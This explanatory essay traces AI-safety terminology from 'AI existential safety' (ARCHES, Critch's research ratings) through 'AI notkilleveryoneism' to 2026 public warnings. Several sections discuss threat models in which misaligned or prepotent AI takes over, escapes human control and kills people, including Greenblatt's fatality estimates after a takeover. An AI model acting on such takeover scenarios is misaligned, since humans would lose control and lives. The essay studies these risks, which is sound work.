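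Critch and Krueger summarised how present-day AI bears on existential safety in three claims:

1. Deploying present-day AI does not pose an existential risk, because the systems can do too little and people use them for too few things.
2. Present-day AI has safety problems, and solutions to them could improve existential safety if they also work for more powerful systems.
3. Present-day AI raises other problems, such as fairness, accountability and transparency, which could later become matters of existential safety.

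An accompanying diagram shows how AI safety, AI ethics and existential safety are related. On the podcast, Critch said safety and ethics both contribute to existential safety.

The claim about safety problems comes with a warning that people could gain false confidence from a technique that works on today's cars but fails on more powerful AI. The claim about ethics was more unusual among researchers worried about extinction. Critch and Krueger supported it by comparing AI with human institutions, which can endanger the public if nobody governs them properly.

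The claim that present-day AI poses no existential risk was about the systems of 2020 and needs to be checked again as AI improves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes systems that their own makers thought too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Nobody had said anything similar about self-driving cars, though the makers' judgment doesn't show that these systems could cause extinction.

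### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger wanted to describe dangerous AI without assuming that it would be smarter than people at everything. They called an AI system or technology *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. This is a high bar, because humanity's changes include the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

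Superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, is a higher threshold than prepotence. A virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself because it only has to defeat the animal's immune system. Similarly, an AI that copied itself and used up the Earth's resources faster than people could respond would be prepotent even if it were bad at poetry and physics. Critch and Krueger thought that AI could also become prepotent by outdoing the world's scientists and engineers, or by manipulating nations into giving up their resources. CHAI announced their report on 30 May 2020 and described prepotence as more likely to arrive before superintelligence.

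They also counted any collection of automated decision-makers as an AI system, whether or not its parts cooperate. So the systems of the thousand competing companies could be prepotent together even if people could easily switch off any one of them.

The report places prepotent AI between a broader category and a narrower one:

| Kind of AI | What people can still do after its deployment |
|---|---|
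| Transformative | They may be able to stop or reverse its effects on the world. |
| Prepotent | They may be able to steer its effects, but not to stop or reverse them. |
| Misaligned prepotent | They cannot prevent human extinction. |

Critch and Krueger used "misaligned" in an unusual sense, to describe a prepotent AI that humanity would not survive. A prepotent AI that ignored everyone's wishes but left people alive in a few reserves would not be misaligned. They offered "unsurvivable AI" as another name for the same category. That name would have been better, since readers already had several definitions of alignment to keep apart.

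Critch and Krueger argued that prepotent AI would probably kill everyone unless people made a great effort to prevent it. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would take away something people need. If, for illustration, there were ten such conditions and each independently had a 90% chance of lasting, the chance that all ten would last would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

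The weakness of this argument is that nobody will choose an AI at random from all possible ones. People will try to build AI that keeps them alive, and a system that protects the air will probably protect the water too. Critch and Krueger acknowledged that the risk depends on which systems people are likely to build, and so on how much work goes into safety. They didn't estimate the risk, but asked why anyone should take it when people could build very useful AI that was not prepotent.

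### Delegation

The word "alignment" was awkward for their next point because its meaning is fairly clear for one AI system and one person, but much less clear for a system and several people who disagree. It is also unclear whether a group of systems is aligned when each serves its own user, or only when their combined behaviour is aligned too.

Critch and Krueger therefore used the word "delegation": people want something done and hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. This made sense for any number of people and systems. It also kept attention on the people, who remain accountable for what they delegate. They divided delegation into four types, always putting the number of humans first. A company or government counts as one human if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one. The examples in this table are invented:

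| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human** | *Single/single:* a traveller asks an AI to book a trip. | *Single/multi:* a shop owner uses one AI to set prices and another to order stock. |
| **Several humans** | *Multi/single:* a town's residents share an AI that controls the traffic lights. | *Multi/multi:* rival investment firms' AI systems trade shares with each other. |

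The shop's pricing system might advertise a discount on something that the other system has stopped ordering, even though both serve the same owner. The traffic system has to decide how long drivers wait so that buses can pass, which is the same problem as Ann and Ben's. In the share market, each firm watches its own system and nobody is in charge of the whole market. Critch and Krueger attributed the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 to trading algorithms run by competing firms.

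They thought people needed three abilities to delegate well. *Comprehension* is understanding how an AI system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is telling it what it should do. *Control* is keeping or regaining command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by shutting the system down. They used these abilities and the four types of delegation to organise 29 research directions.

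### Why success with one human and one AI may not be enough

Critch and Krueger expected single/single delegation to turn quickly into the other types, and called this the multiplicity thesis. Once one person could delegate effectively to a powerful AI, other people would want to share control of it, its makers would want to sell copies, and rival groups would want to build their own.

Many AI systems can then do harm together even if each does exactly what its user wants. Suppose each of the thousand competing companies can run a process that earns it 10 and causes 20 of environmental damage, spread evenly over all the companies. A company suffers only 0.02 of the damage it causes, so running the process leaves it 9.98 better off, whatever the others do. If every company runs it, each earns 10 and suffers 20, for a net loss of 10. Aligning the AI systems more closely with their owners would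 not help, because each system already does what its owner wants.

Critch and Krueger described how competition of this kind could end in extinction. Idealistic people might set up companies run entirely by AI, perhaps to make finance or manufacturing more efficient. Other AI-run companies might take over mining, oil drilling and forestry. If all these companies together could sustain an economy without people, people would have nothing left to trade and no influence over the companies. The companies might then use up resources or pollute the Earth until people could no longer live on it. This could happen without anyone having decided to build a prepotent AI, and no particular person would be responsible for making it safe.

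They also gave reasons for optimism. Scientists discovered in 1973 that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had agreed in the Montreal Protocol to ban their production. Powerful AI might help people reach such agreements faster. But generals entered the First World War with machine guns and without an adequate idea of how to fight against them. The two authors didn't say which precedent was more likely to apply, but they recommended working on multi/multi delegation before the world needed it.

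On the podcast, Critch went further, saying he thought externalities (harms to people other than those who cause them) were more likely to cause extinction than a failure to align individual systems. He also thought companies would have to solve single/single alignment for commercial reasons, since nobody can sell a powerful product that doesn't do what its buyer wants. As soon as they solved it, they would release the technology, and there would be no time left to prepare.

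### Critch's five definitions

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published on 19 November, set out the vocabulary more fully. He complained that blogs such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum treated "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" almost as synonyms. In slightly simpler words, he defined these and two neighbouring terms as follows:

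| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| AI existential safety | Preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that are morally as significant as human extinction, or more so |
| AI safety | Getting AI systems to avoid risks in general, from car crashes to extinction |
| AI ethics | Principles that AI developers and AI systems should follow |
| AI governance | Identifying and enforcing norms for AI developers and AI systems |
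| AI alignment | Getting an AI system to try to do, or to succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants |

The definition of alignment covers both intent alignment and what Critch called impact alignment, which requires the AI to succeed. The AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges has intent alignment but not impact alignment. Critch knew that some people used "alignment" to mean making the whole development of AI fit human values. He thought AI researchers had already settled on the narrower meaning, and suggested "humanitarian AI governance" for the broader aim.

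Critch's definition of existential safety was wider than the one in ARCHES. The poor future and the general's coup could count if their results were morally as bad as extinction. This brought the term close to Bostrom's "existential risk", but it brought back the arguments about values that ARCHES had avoided. Two people who agree on every fact about a dictatorship may still disagree about whether it is as bad as extinction. Critch would have preferred to keep "existential risk" for risks to humanity's existence and to call the others "existential-level" risks, but he thought it might be too late to change the usage.

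He argued that the terms needed to stay separate for the sake of everyone who used them. People working on extinction shouldn't have to discuss it in terms of self-driving cars, and the useful technical problems that alignment researchers were solving deserved a name that did not "secretly mean 'preventing human extinction'". He also expected newcomers to take "safety" and "alignment" at face value, so the private meanings would not last.

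### The ratings

Critch then scored ten areas of AI research out of 10 on three measures. "Helpfulness" was his estimate of how much further work in an area would help existential safety, given how people were likely to use it. "Educational value" was how much a researcher concerned with existential safety could learn from it. "Neglect" was how far technical progress fell short of what was needed. He called the scores entirely subjective and said he had made almost no allowance for other researchers' opinions.

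| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | AI that keeps working in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems that interact | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Preference learning | AI that learns what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 |
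| Side-effect minimisation | AI that avoids unintended changes | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Human–robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Interpretability | How people can understand an AI's reasoning | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Fairness | AI that makes fair decisions | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Accountability | Holding AI systems and their makers to account | 8 | 3 | 7 |

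The last three areas involve several humans, and their average score for helpfulness is 7. The other seven average about 3.6.

Critch gave 1 out of 10 to preference learning, which was among the main topics in alignment research. He expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers and sell them things. He also said alignment work was generally unhelpful, because it would bring powerful AI into use sooner and leave governments less time to agree on treaties. He posted this on the Alignment Forum and apologised to anyone it might offend.

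The earlier illustrative calculation shows his worry. Raising P(aligned) from 0.8 to 0.9 increased the chance of a good outcome from 0.58 to 0.64. But suppose the same research also brought AI to market before anyone was ready for it, and so reduced the chance of a good outcome given aligned AI from 0.7 to 0.6. The overall chance of a good outcome would then be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, which is below the original 0.58, so the research would have done harm. The two effects would cancel out if the chance given aligned AI fell to about 0.63 instead.

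Critch rated fairness and accountability highly because of "governance demands", his term for public pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. A company can dismiss a demand as impossible more easily if the necessary technique is ten years away than if researchers have already published it. He therefore wanted computer scientists to work out what the public would demand over the next 10–30 years and to show in advance that companies could comply. Interpretability scored well partly because institutions that can see into each other's AI systems may find it easier to cooperate.

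He also pointed out that if AI systems do something a million times, each operation must be about 99.99994% safe for people to be 55% sure that none causes a catastrophe, since 0.9999994 to the millionth power is about 0.55. This assumes the operations fail independently, but copies of one system may share the same faults, so they could all fail at once or not at all.

### The replies

Christiano, whose definition of intent alignment Critch had adopted, commented on Critch's post that he strongly agreed with having separate terms and generally liked the definitions, though "AI existential safety forum" would be a bit of a mouthful. He disagreed with the ratings because he thought that giving developers better control over what their AI systems are trying to do would directly reduce the risk, by making those systems less likely to do things nobody wants. He also thought that firms and governments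 could use aligned AI much as individuals could, and that it could help them negotiate.

Part of the disagreement was about when companies release AI. Critch assumed that they wait until a system is reliable enough, so research on reliability mostly brings the release forward. Christiano thought they weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a company scores both out of 10. If it releases its AI as soon as reliability reaches 6, research only changes the date. If it waits until the two scores add up to 12, research might lead it to release a system that scores 8 for reliability and 4 for speed instead of 6 for each, so the public gets a safer product. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in practice that he could treat it as the only factor. That seems too strong, because companies release unreliable products that are good in other ways.

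A commenter called Nisan identified an even more important assumption. Critch's ratings make sense if alignment is easy enough that any AI good enough to sell is also aligned enough not to cause a catastrophe. Nisan didn't believe this, and expected companies to release carelessly aligned AI unless people made a special effort to prevent it. Better alignment techniques might also support a governance demand that companies not sell AI that does what literally nobody wants.

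Rohin Shah, who ran the alignment newsletter, argued that most governance demands will be vague, such as a demand for fairness, and that somebody has to train AI systems to meet them. Methods close to preference learning are one way to do so. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that Critch trusted governance demands too much. Regulators often favour established companies over new competitors, for example, so researchers should first ask whether a demand is a good one.

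Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, described how the future might depend on how fast people learn to align one AI with one user and all AI with society. If they fail at both, the future contains almost nothing of value. If they succeed only with individual users, a small group might take absolute power. If they succeed at both, everyone benefits. Kosoy was not convinced that aligning AI with society should be the main focus, because that depends on how hard each task is and whether one has to come first. Christiano asked why a group that already had absolute power would use a technique for sharing it.

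Critch later replied that AI systems have to fit into society as well as serve their users, which means being transparent and visibly fair. He thought this was necessary to reduce existential risk to a tolerable level, such as below 3% or 1%. He now estimated that the largest share of that risk came from problems other than individual systems having the wrong objectives.

*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* came out a month before Critch's post and is more useful evidence about the words themselves. Its author had assumed that solving alignment would prevent an existential catastrophe, and had never questioned this or seen anyone question it on the Alignment Forum. The author doubted that they could even have asked the question properly without separate terms. This is one reader's experience, but it is exactly the confusion that Critch and Krueger hoped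 to prevent. Christiano saw the difference without the terms, and they did not change his priorities.

### Use since 2020

Institutions adopted the name more readily than individual researchers did. The Future of Life Institute awards Vitalik Buterin fellowships "in AI Existential Safety" to doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline: A History of AI Existential Safety*, a book chapter from Open Book Publishers, dates the start of formal work on the subject to the 2000s, well before ARCHES.

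Krueger, who often shortens the name to "AI x-safety", was a founding research director at the UK government's AI Security Institute alongside Yarin Gal. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he recalls that Gal called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. Krueger says that people had popularised the longer name to fight the dilution of "AI safety", a phrase they had earlier broadened to make their work respectable. Gal's choice suggests that the longer name did make a real distinction, but also that it may put off people who happily work on "AI safety" and don't want to join a field named after the end of humanity.

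The name is most prominent in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade AI companies. The first edition, released in December 2024, had a category called "Existential Safety Strategy", according to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. A year later, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) listed the category as "Existential Safety".

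In the latest edition, from July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Existential safety was the weakest of the six categories across the industry. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each received a C- for current harms and an F for existential safety, a difference that a single "safety" grade would not show.

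The category covers a company's existential safety strategy, its monitoring and control of its own AI, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The experts gave OpenAI some credit for calling for governance institutions. But grades for individual companies can't easily capture the danger that worried Critch most, which comes from what many companies do together. The experts also questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability, one of the two areas he had rated highest, arguing that "detection is not prevention", though he had valued it partly as a way to help institutions cooperate.

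The Index is weaker evidence of wide adoption than it looks. The Future of Life Institute lists Krueger and Russell among the panel's seven experts, and notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential risk strategy. News outlets repeat the name when they report the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) uses "existential safety" as the name of one category. But the headline of Kulp's Fortune article, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025), calls the whole Index "an existential safety index", although five of its six categories are about other things.

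## "AI notkilleveryoneism", from 2022

"AI notkilleveryoneism" is a half-joking term for the aim that AI should not kill all humans. Some of the people most worried about extinction began using this deliberately undignified name while the Future of Life Institute was using "AI existential safety" for its fellowships and report cards.

People commonly credit Yudkowsky with coining "AI notkilleveryoneism" on Twitter. The complaint behind the term was in print by 2022, but the term's own date is less certain. An online dictionary entry, legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism*, which uses Wiktionary data, also credits Yudkowsky and dates the term to 2023. The earliest firmly dated uses are from the first months of that year. In March 2023 Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, introduced a technical post, also listed on MIRI's website, as being about a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". His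 only explanation of the term was the word in brackets, so he probably expected many readers to know it already, which would fit a coinage in 2022 or very early in 2023.

The dictionary defines the term as AI safety in the sense of preventing harms "such as literal human extinction". Because of the "such as", a reader could again include car crashes, which the new word was supposed to exclude.

### The complaint about "safety" and "alignment"

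Critch noticed around 2016 that "AI safety" was becoming a euphemism. Krueger describes what happened next in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. People tried to separate "short-term safety" from "long-term safety". The first term grouped research on fairness and accountability with work on self-driving cars, though the two fields were almost unrelated, and the distinction implied that existential risk was far off. Others replaced "safety", which they found too broad, with "AI alignment", which they used specifically for keeping a superintelligent AI from going rogue and killing everyone.

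Outsiders could easily miss all this. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had taken a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

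In a LessWrong discussion, one participant quoted Yudkowsky as complaining that "AI safety" now meant short-term topics that were easy to publish and fund and that appealed to the academic left. Another participant replied that most people call those topics AI ethics, so perhaps nobody had taken the word "safety" away. Researchers who study bias objected that using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that discrimination by an AI system is not a safety matter for the people it harms. They also thought the word "alignment" could make harms sound milder than they were.

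### A very low bar

In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, published on 7 October, Soares (2022) explained why he avoided the word "safety" and said he worked on "alignment" instead. He added that "alignment" was slowly sliding backwards "on the semantic treadmill" and that he might need a new word soon, and five months later he was using one.

Soares objected that the word "safety" made one part of the problem sound like the whole, and suggested that researchers would succeed by building a safe but useless AGI, when people already know how to build AI that doesn't destroy the world. He wanted an AGI that could do something important enough to end the period in which somebody else might build a dangerous one. He also thought the word attracted people who would refuse any risk, however large the benefit. His larger aim was to use AI to bring about a nearly ideal long-term future,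 without "slaughtering literally everybody as a side-effect".

When he did call an AGI "safe", he meant that deploying it had no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This is a very low standard, since an AGI that only just met it would kill more than 500 million people in expectation.

Soares defended the standard by comparing it with a known result about unreliable computations. If a program answers yes-or-no questions correctly 51% of the time and its errors are independent, running it 10,001 times and taking the majority answer gives the right answer about 98% of the time. The comparison is loose, since people can't deploy a dangerous AGI 10,001 times and keep the most common result. But Soares only needed the weaker claim that anyone who can get the risk of a powerful AGI down to 50% has probably solved most of the problem and can get the risk much lower.

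One reply suggested "AGI safety" as the least bad name for the work of making AGIs that don't kill everyone. That name would have excluded most self-driving car crashes.

### "If there are any survivors"

Soares took his standard from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, in which Yudkowsky wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." Yudkowsky wanted to correct readers who thought he was asking for a proof of safety or a perfect outcome, and said he would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in getting below near-certainty that everyone would die, and that anyone who managed this could probably bring the chance below 5% with only slightly more effort. He therefore did not consider dilemmas about whom an AI should save an interesting part of the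 problem.

Taken as a definition, the remark conflicts with the billion-death standard in the same passage, since an AI that killed all but a thousand people would not have killed everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) later used the more formal word "omnicidal" for events that kill all or almost all humans, a standard that would also count that case as a failure. The following table applies the three standards to some invented outcomes, treating each as certain.

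| Outcome | Does anyone survive? | Does AI kill a billion people or fewer? | Is omnicide avoided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | No | No | No |
| A thousand people survive | Yes | No | No |
| Two billion people die | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody dies, but the general rules for ever | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The general's permanent dictatorship meets all three standards. If the existence of survivors showed that alignment had been solved, the coup would count as a solution. Christiano would also call the general's system aligned, but he would still call it aligned if it misunderstood an order and killed everyone by accident. Under Yudkowsky's test, that would be a failure.

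Yudkowsky was surely making a claim about how hard alignment is, not proposing a definition. He expected that a powerful AGI built with existing techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. If only an aligned AGI would leave anyone alive, then the existence of survivors would be good evidence of alignment.

But the remark ties alignment to survival, and most of the other new terms were meant to separate them. "Notkilleveryoneism" could have done this well, because it names an outcome without specifying how to reach it. A treaty that kept everyone from building superintelligent AI could achieve that outcome without aligning anything. Soares equated the two again in his phrase "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem".

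The term also leaves out everything people might want beyond survival. *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (2023), a May post on Scott Worley's blog, welcomed how people could suddenly talk openly about the danger after the Future of Life Institute's open letter that spring calling for a pause, and Yudkowsky's response to it. But the post said it still felt weird to talk about stakes "higher than merely killing all humans".

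### A silly name

The most obvious objection was that the word sounds silly, as a LessWrong user called bhauth wrote in a 2023 post. The word is also long, hard to read without hyphens, and has no good form for a person, since "notkilleveryoneist" is awkward as a professional title.

The term's silliness protected it from dilution. A company might describe a chatbot that swears less as progress in safety or alignment, but would look ridiculous calling it progress in notkilleveryoneism. The silliness also kept institutions from adopting the word, since a university can more easily accept a fellowship in "AI existential safety".

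A critic on LessWrong made the more practical objection that the movement had no name its own members endorsed. People who feared extinction had called themselves the AI safety or AI alignment community. Yudkowsky had campaigned to replace those names, but few people had adopted the new one. If outsiders said "AI safety", somebody told them that this now meant a different group, and if they said "doomers", somebody told them they were being rude. The critic disliked both options but preferred being rude to being inaccurate, and offered to switch as soon as the movement agreed on a name.

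This is a fair complaint, because a group that rejects every existing name for itself can't expect outsiders to wait for a new one. Some members didn't mind the nickname. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sometimes calls himself a doomer because "it sounds cool", though he concedes that this is probably bad public relations.

### Two reasons not to want everyone dead

The blogger nostalgebraist thought the word was misleading. "And who on earth would want to be a not-notkilleveryoneist?" he asked. But he argued that people who used these plain words didn't mean them in the ordinary sense. Everyone now alive will die, probably within a hundred years, with or without AI. In his view, the doomers' real concern was what would happen over the following millions of years and whose values would shape it.

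Byrnes (2024), in *Response to nostalgebraist*, answered that doomers have two reasons for opposing extinction by AI. They don't want the long-term future they think would follow. They are also humans who don't want AIs to murder them, and some have children with plans for their own lives. Both reasons are sincere, and people who want a problem solved may lead with the one others grasp more easily. Byrnes added that the average person has every right not to be murdered and probably has no carefully worked-out opinion about the far future.

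This seems right as a defence of the word's users, since nobody has to give all their reasons at once. But the two reasons can support different outcomes. An AI could let everyone now alive live out a long and comfortable life, prevent them from having children, and then fill the galaxy with paperclips. Somebody who cared only about not being murdered might accept this, since the AI kills nobody, but somebody who cared mainly about the far future would regard it as nearly as bad as a massacre. Another AI could kill everyone and then fill the galaxy with beings who live happy and interesting lives. Byrnes and nostalgebraist agree that a future without humans could conceivably be a good one. An average person who had joined a campaign called notkilleveryoneism would be surprised that some of its leaders had to think about that case.

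### Would AI kill literally everyone?

A commenter on Byrnes's post, probably Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, objected more directly. He put the chance that misaligned AIs would kill literally all humans if they took over below 50%, though he saw a substantial chance that at least a billion people would die. He suggested that people said "kill literally everyone" because it was convenient in a sentence and in a story, even though it was less accurate. He compared them with somebody who works on limiting Vladimir Putin's power and calls this "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism". If asked whether Putin was likely to kill everybody in the United States, this person would have to say no, and then explain that the real worry was war and bad people holding power for a long time.

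Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from Redwood Research, gives the argument in detail. He supposes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power and asks how many people would die. He estimates that about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. He also counts people as dead if they are changed so drastically against their will that they would consider it as bad as dying.

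The largest danger is that AIs would kill everyone as a side effect of expanding industry as fast as possible, which might involve boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for materials. But Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and require giving up less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. So even an AI that cared about humans only very slightly might keep them alive, perhaps in a shelter on a ruined planet.

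Why would it care even slightly? It might have picked up some concern for people in training. Or somebody else might pay it to spare them, such as aliens it met later who cared about such things. Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive of some kind at about 85%. He also lists reasons why a small motive might not be enough. The AIs might be impatient, or be racing one another too fiercely to spare any resources, or simply never get around to it. Human organisations are notoriously bad at acting on very minor priorities, however cheap they are. He gives these reasons a combined weight of about 20%, so people would be saved in about 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% of cases. After allowing for AIs with stronger motives, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at these figures:

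| How everyone might die, given an AI takeover | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| The AIs expand industry and destroy what people need to live | about 15% |
| The AIs kill people in order to take power or keep it | about 5% |
| The AIs specifically want people dead, or want to do something as bad to them | about 4% |

These add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly 26 percentage points to the expected share of people who die and brings the total to about half.

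The estimate depends heavily on the 85%. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. This reader thought an AI would care about humans in a way they would recognise only if alignment had gone very well, in which case there would have been no takeover. A botched version of the same goal might produce crude simulated humans who praise the AI all day. With 12% in place of 85%, the chance that a small motive saves people falls from 68% to about 10%.

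Levin recalls in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that Greenblatt's notes prompted much interesting discussion. Another estimate put expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%, partly because an AI might not weigh costs so calmly and might attack people even at great risk to itself. Opinions had differed similarly in 2023, when one reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover closer to 50% than to 99%.

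Yudkowsky and Soares had partly conceded the point. The commenter on Byrnes's post quoted Yudkowsky saying he sometimes mentions that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Yudkowsky thought this covered the relevant hopes and uncertainties without getting into questions that most people wouldn't think about sensibly. Soares was "somewhat persuaded" that leaving out such possibilities altogether could mislead people. Byrnes linked to the comment from his post. He said he didn't use the word "notkilleveryoneism" but would check whether his estimate of extinction risk was much lower than that of takeover risk.

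Greenblatt doesn't think the number should change what most people do. After a takeover, people would have lost control of the future whether or not they survived. But the number does affect which name is accurate. If the chance of a takeover were, for illustration, 20%, then on his figures the chance of extinction through takeover would be 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%, while the chance of permanently losing control would still be close to 20%. "Notkilleveryoneism" would then describe only about a quarter of the risk that people working to prevent takeover are trying to reduce. "Existential risk" covers nearly all of it, but needs explaining to anyone outside the field.

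### Who used it

Some people online did adopt the word. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, used it in spring 2023 to label bad arguments against worrying about extinction, and kept using it. The Twitter account "AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes" posted jokes and warnings. Some writers used the word for the movement as well as the aim. In a 2023 argument over what alignment covers, one participant proposed giving the Alignment Forum a similar name.

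The term never became the usual name for the field, even among people who shared the concern. Yudkowsky did not rely on it when he addressed the public. In a March 2023 Time essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he expressed the same idea in plainer words, explaining that he meant safety in the sense of "not killing literally everyone".

### The plain sentence

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. It became a bestseller, according to the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Unlike "notkilleveryoneism", the book's title makes a claim that readers can dispute. Greenblatt noted that his estimates were relevant to the discussion of the book, and they contradict its title. The title also avoids the word "alignment", and readers who know none of the field's vocabulary can work out what course of action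 it recommends.

Similar words reached a far larger audience a year later, when Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted him as saying that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He also called the risk from current models low, according to AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *AI could kill us by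 decade-end* (2026).

Coxon wrote that people had not heard this more often because many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but express fear in private. His explanation resembles Critch's old complaint about euphemism, but comes from someone who had worked inside two of the companies. Coxon didn't want a more colourful vocabulary either. "The word doom is kind of silly," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, and pointed instead to industry leaders who had spoken on the record of possible human extinction. By then his post had more than 115 million views.

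News organisations mostly kept the plain wording. Welch (2026) used it in the headline *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the phrase "could kill all humans" had reverberated through Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington. The coverage is good evidence of which wording spreads, but not of how large the risk is. VandeHei and Allen called the warnings impossible to validate, and reported critics' suspicion that the companies were exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation.

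The plain sentence loses some precision as it spreads. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, had written that AI "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is close to Critch's definition of what AI existential safety should prevent. Headlines left out the words in parentheses. The Associated Press instead softened the claim. Its report, carried in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), paraphrased Coxon as warning that some people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade, a phrase that also covers dangers to far fewer people.

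## "AI x-safety" and the 2023 argument over what alignment covers

"AI x-safety" is short for "AI existential safety", a term Krueger helped introduce in ARCHES. He uses the short form for both the problem of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI and the community working on it. In *A note on terminology* (2023), he complained that this community often used "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" interchangeably. Critch had made the same complaint in 2020.

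Krueger thought that people mostly used "AI alignment" in one of three ways:

1. How to get AI systems to do what we want.
2. How to get AI systems to *try* to do what we want.
3. A new name for AI existential safety, meaning a community of people trying to make human extinction from AI less likely.

He wanted to reserve the word "alignment" for intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what people want. He left it vague whether the designer's or the user's wishes count.

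"Getting AI to do what people want" is too broad a definition of alignment, because most AI research has that aim. Making a speech recogniser more accurate gets it to do more of what its users want, but nobody calls that alignment research. In the comments, Krueger suggested that the best name for this broad aim might be "AI engineering". He added that machine-learning researchers find it "annoying and ridiculous" when people worried about extinction act as if nobody else cared about building systems that work as intended.

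Calling the community "alignment" is also misleading because it suggests that aligning AI is the only way to keep AI from killing everyone. Krueger gave four reasons to think it isn't.

### Does better alignment make people safer?

His most interesting reason was that a moderate improvement in alignment might mainly cause a large increase in demand for AI, so he thought the case for perfect alignment was much stronger than the case for slightly better alignment. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk dated 9 December, Krueger (2023) called this the "ditch of danger". Companies have little reason to deploy an AI that ignores its instructions. As alignment improves, the AI becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and its owner collects the profits while everyone shares the risk. Krueger imagined a system that could earn its owner a billion dollars but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing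 everybody. If companies deployed a million such systems, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one killing everybody would be about 63%.

Some invented numbers show the shape of the ditch:

| How well aligned the AI is | Systems deployed | Chance that each causes a catastrophe | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1% |
| Moderately | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 10% |
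| Very well | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 0.1% |

Between the top two rows, each system becomes ten times safer but companies deploy a hundred times as many, so the overall danger grows. When the risks are small, this happens whenever the number of systems rises by a larger factor than the risk per system falls. Nobody knows the risk per system well enough to say whether real AI behaves like this. If companies would deploy poorly aligned AI anyway, there is no ditch, and every improvement in alignment reduces the danger.

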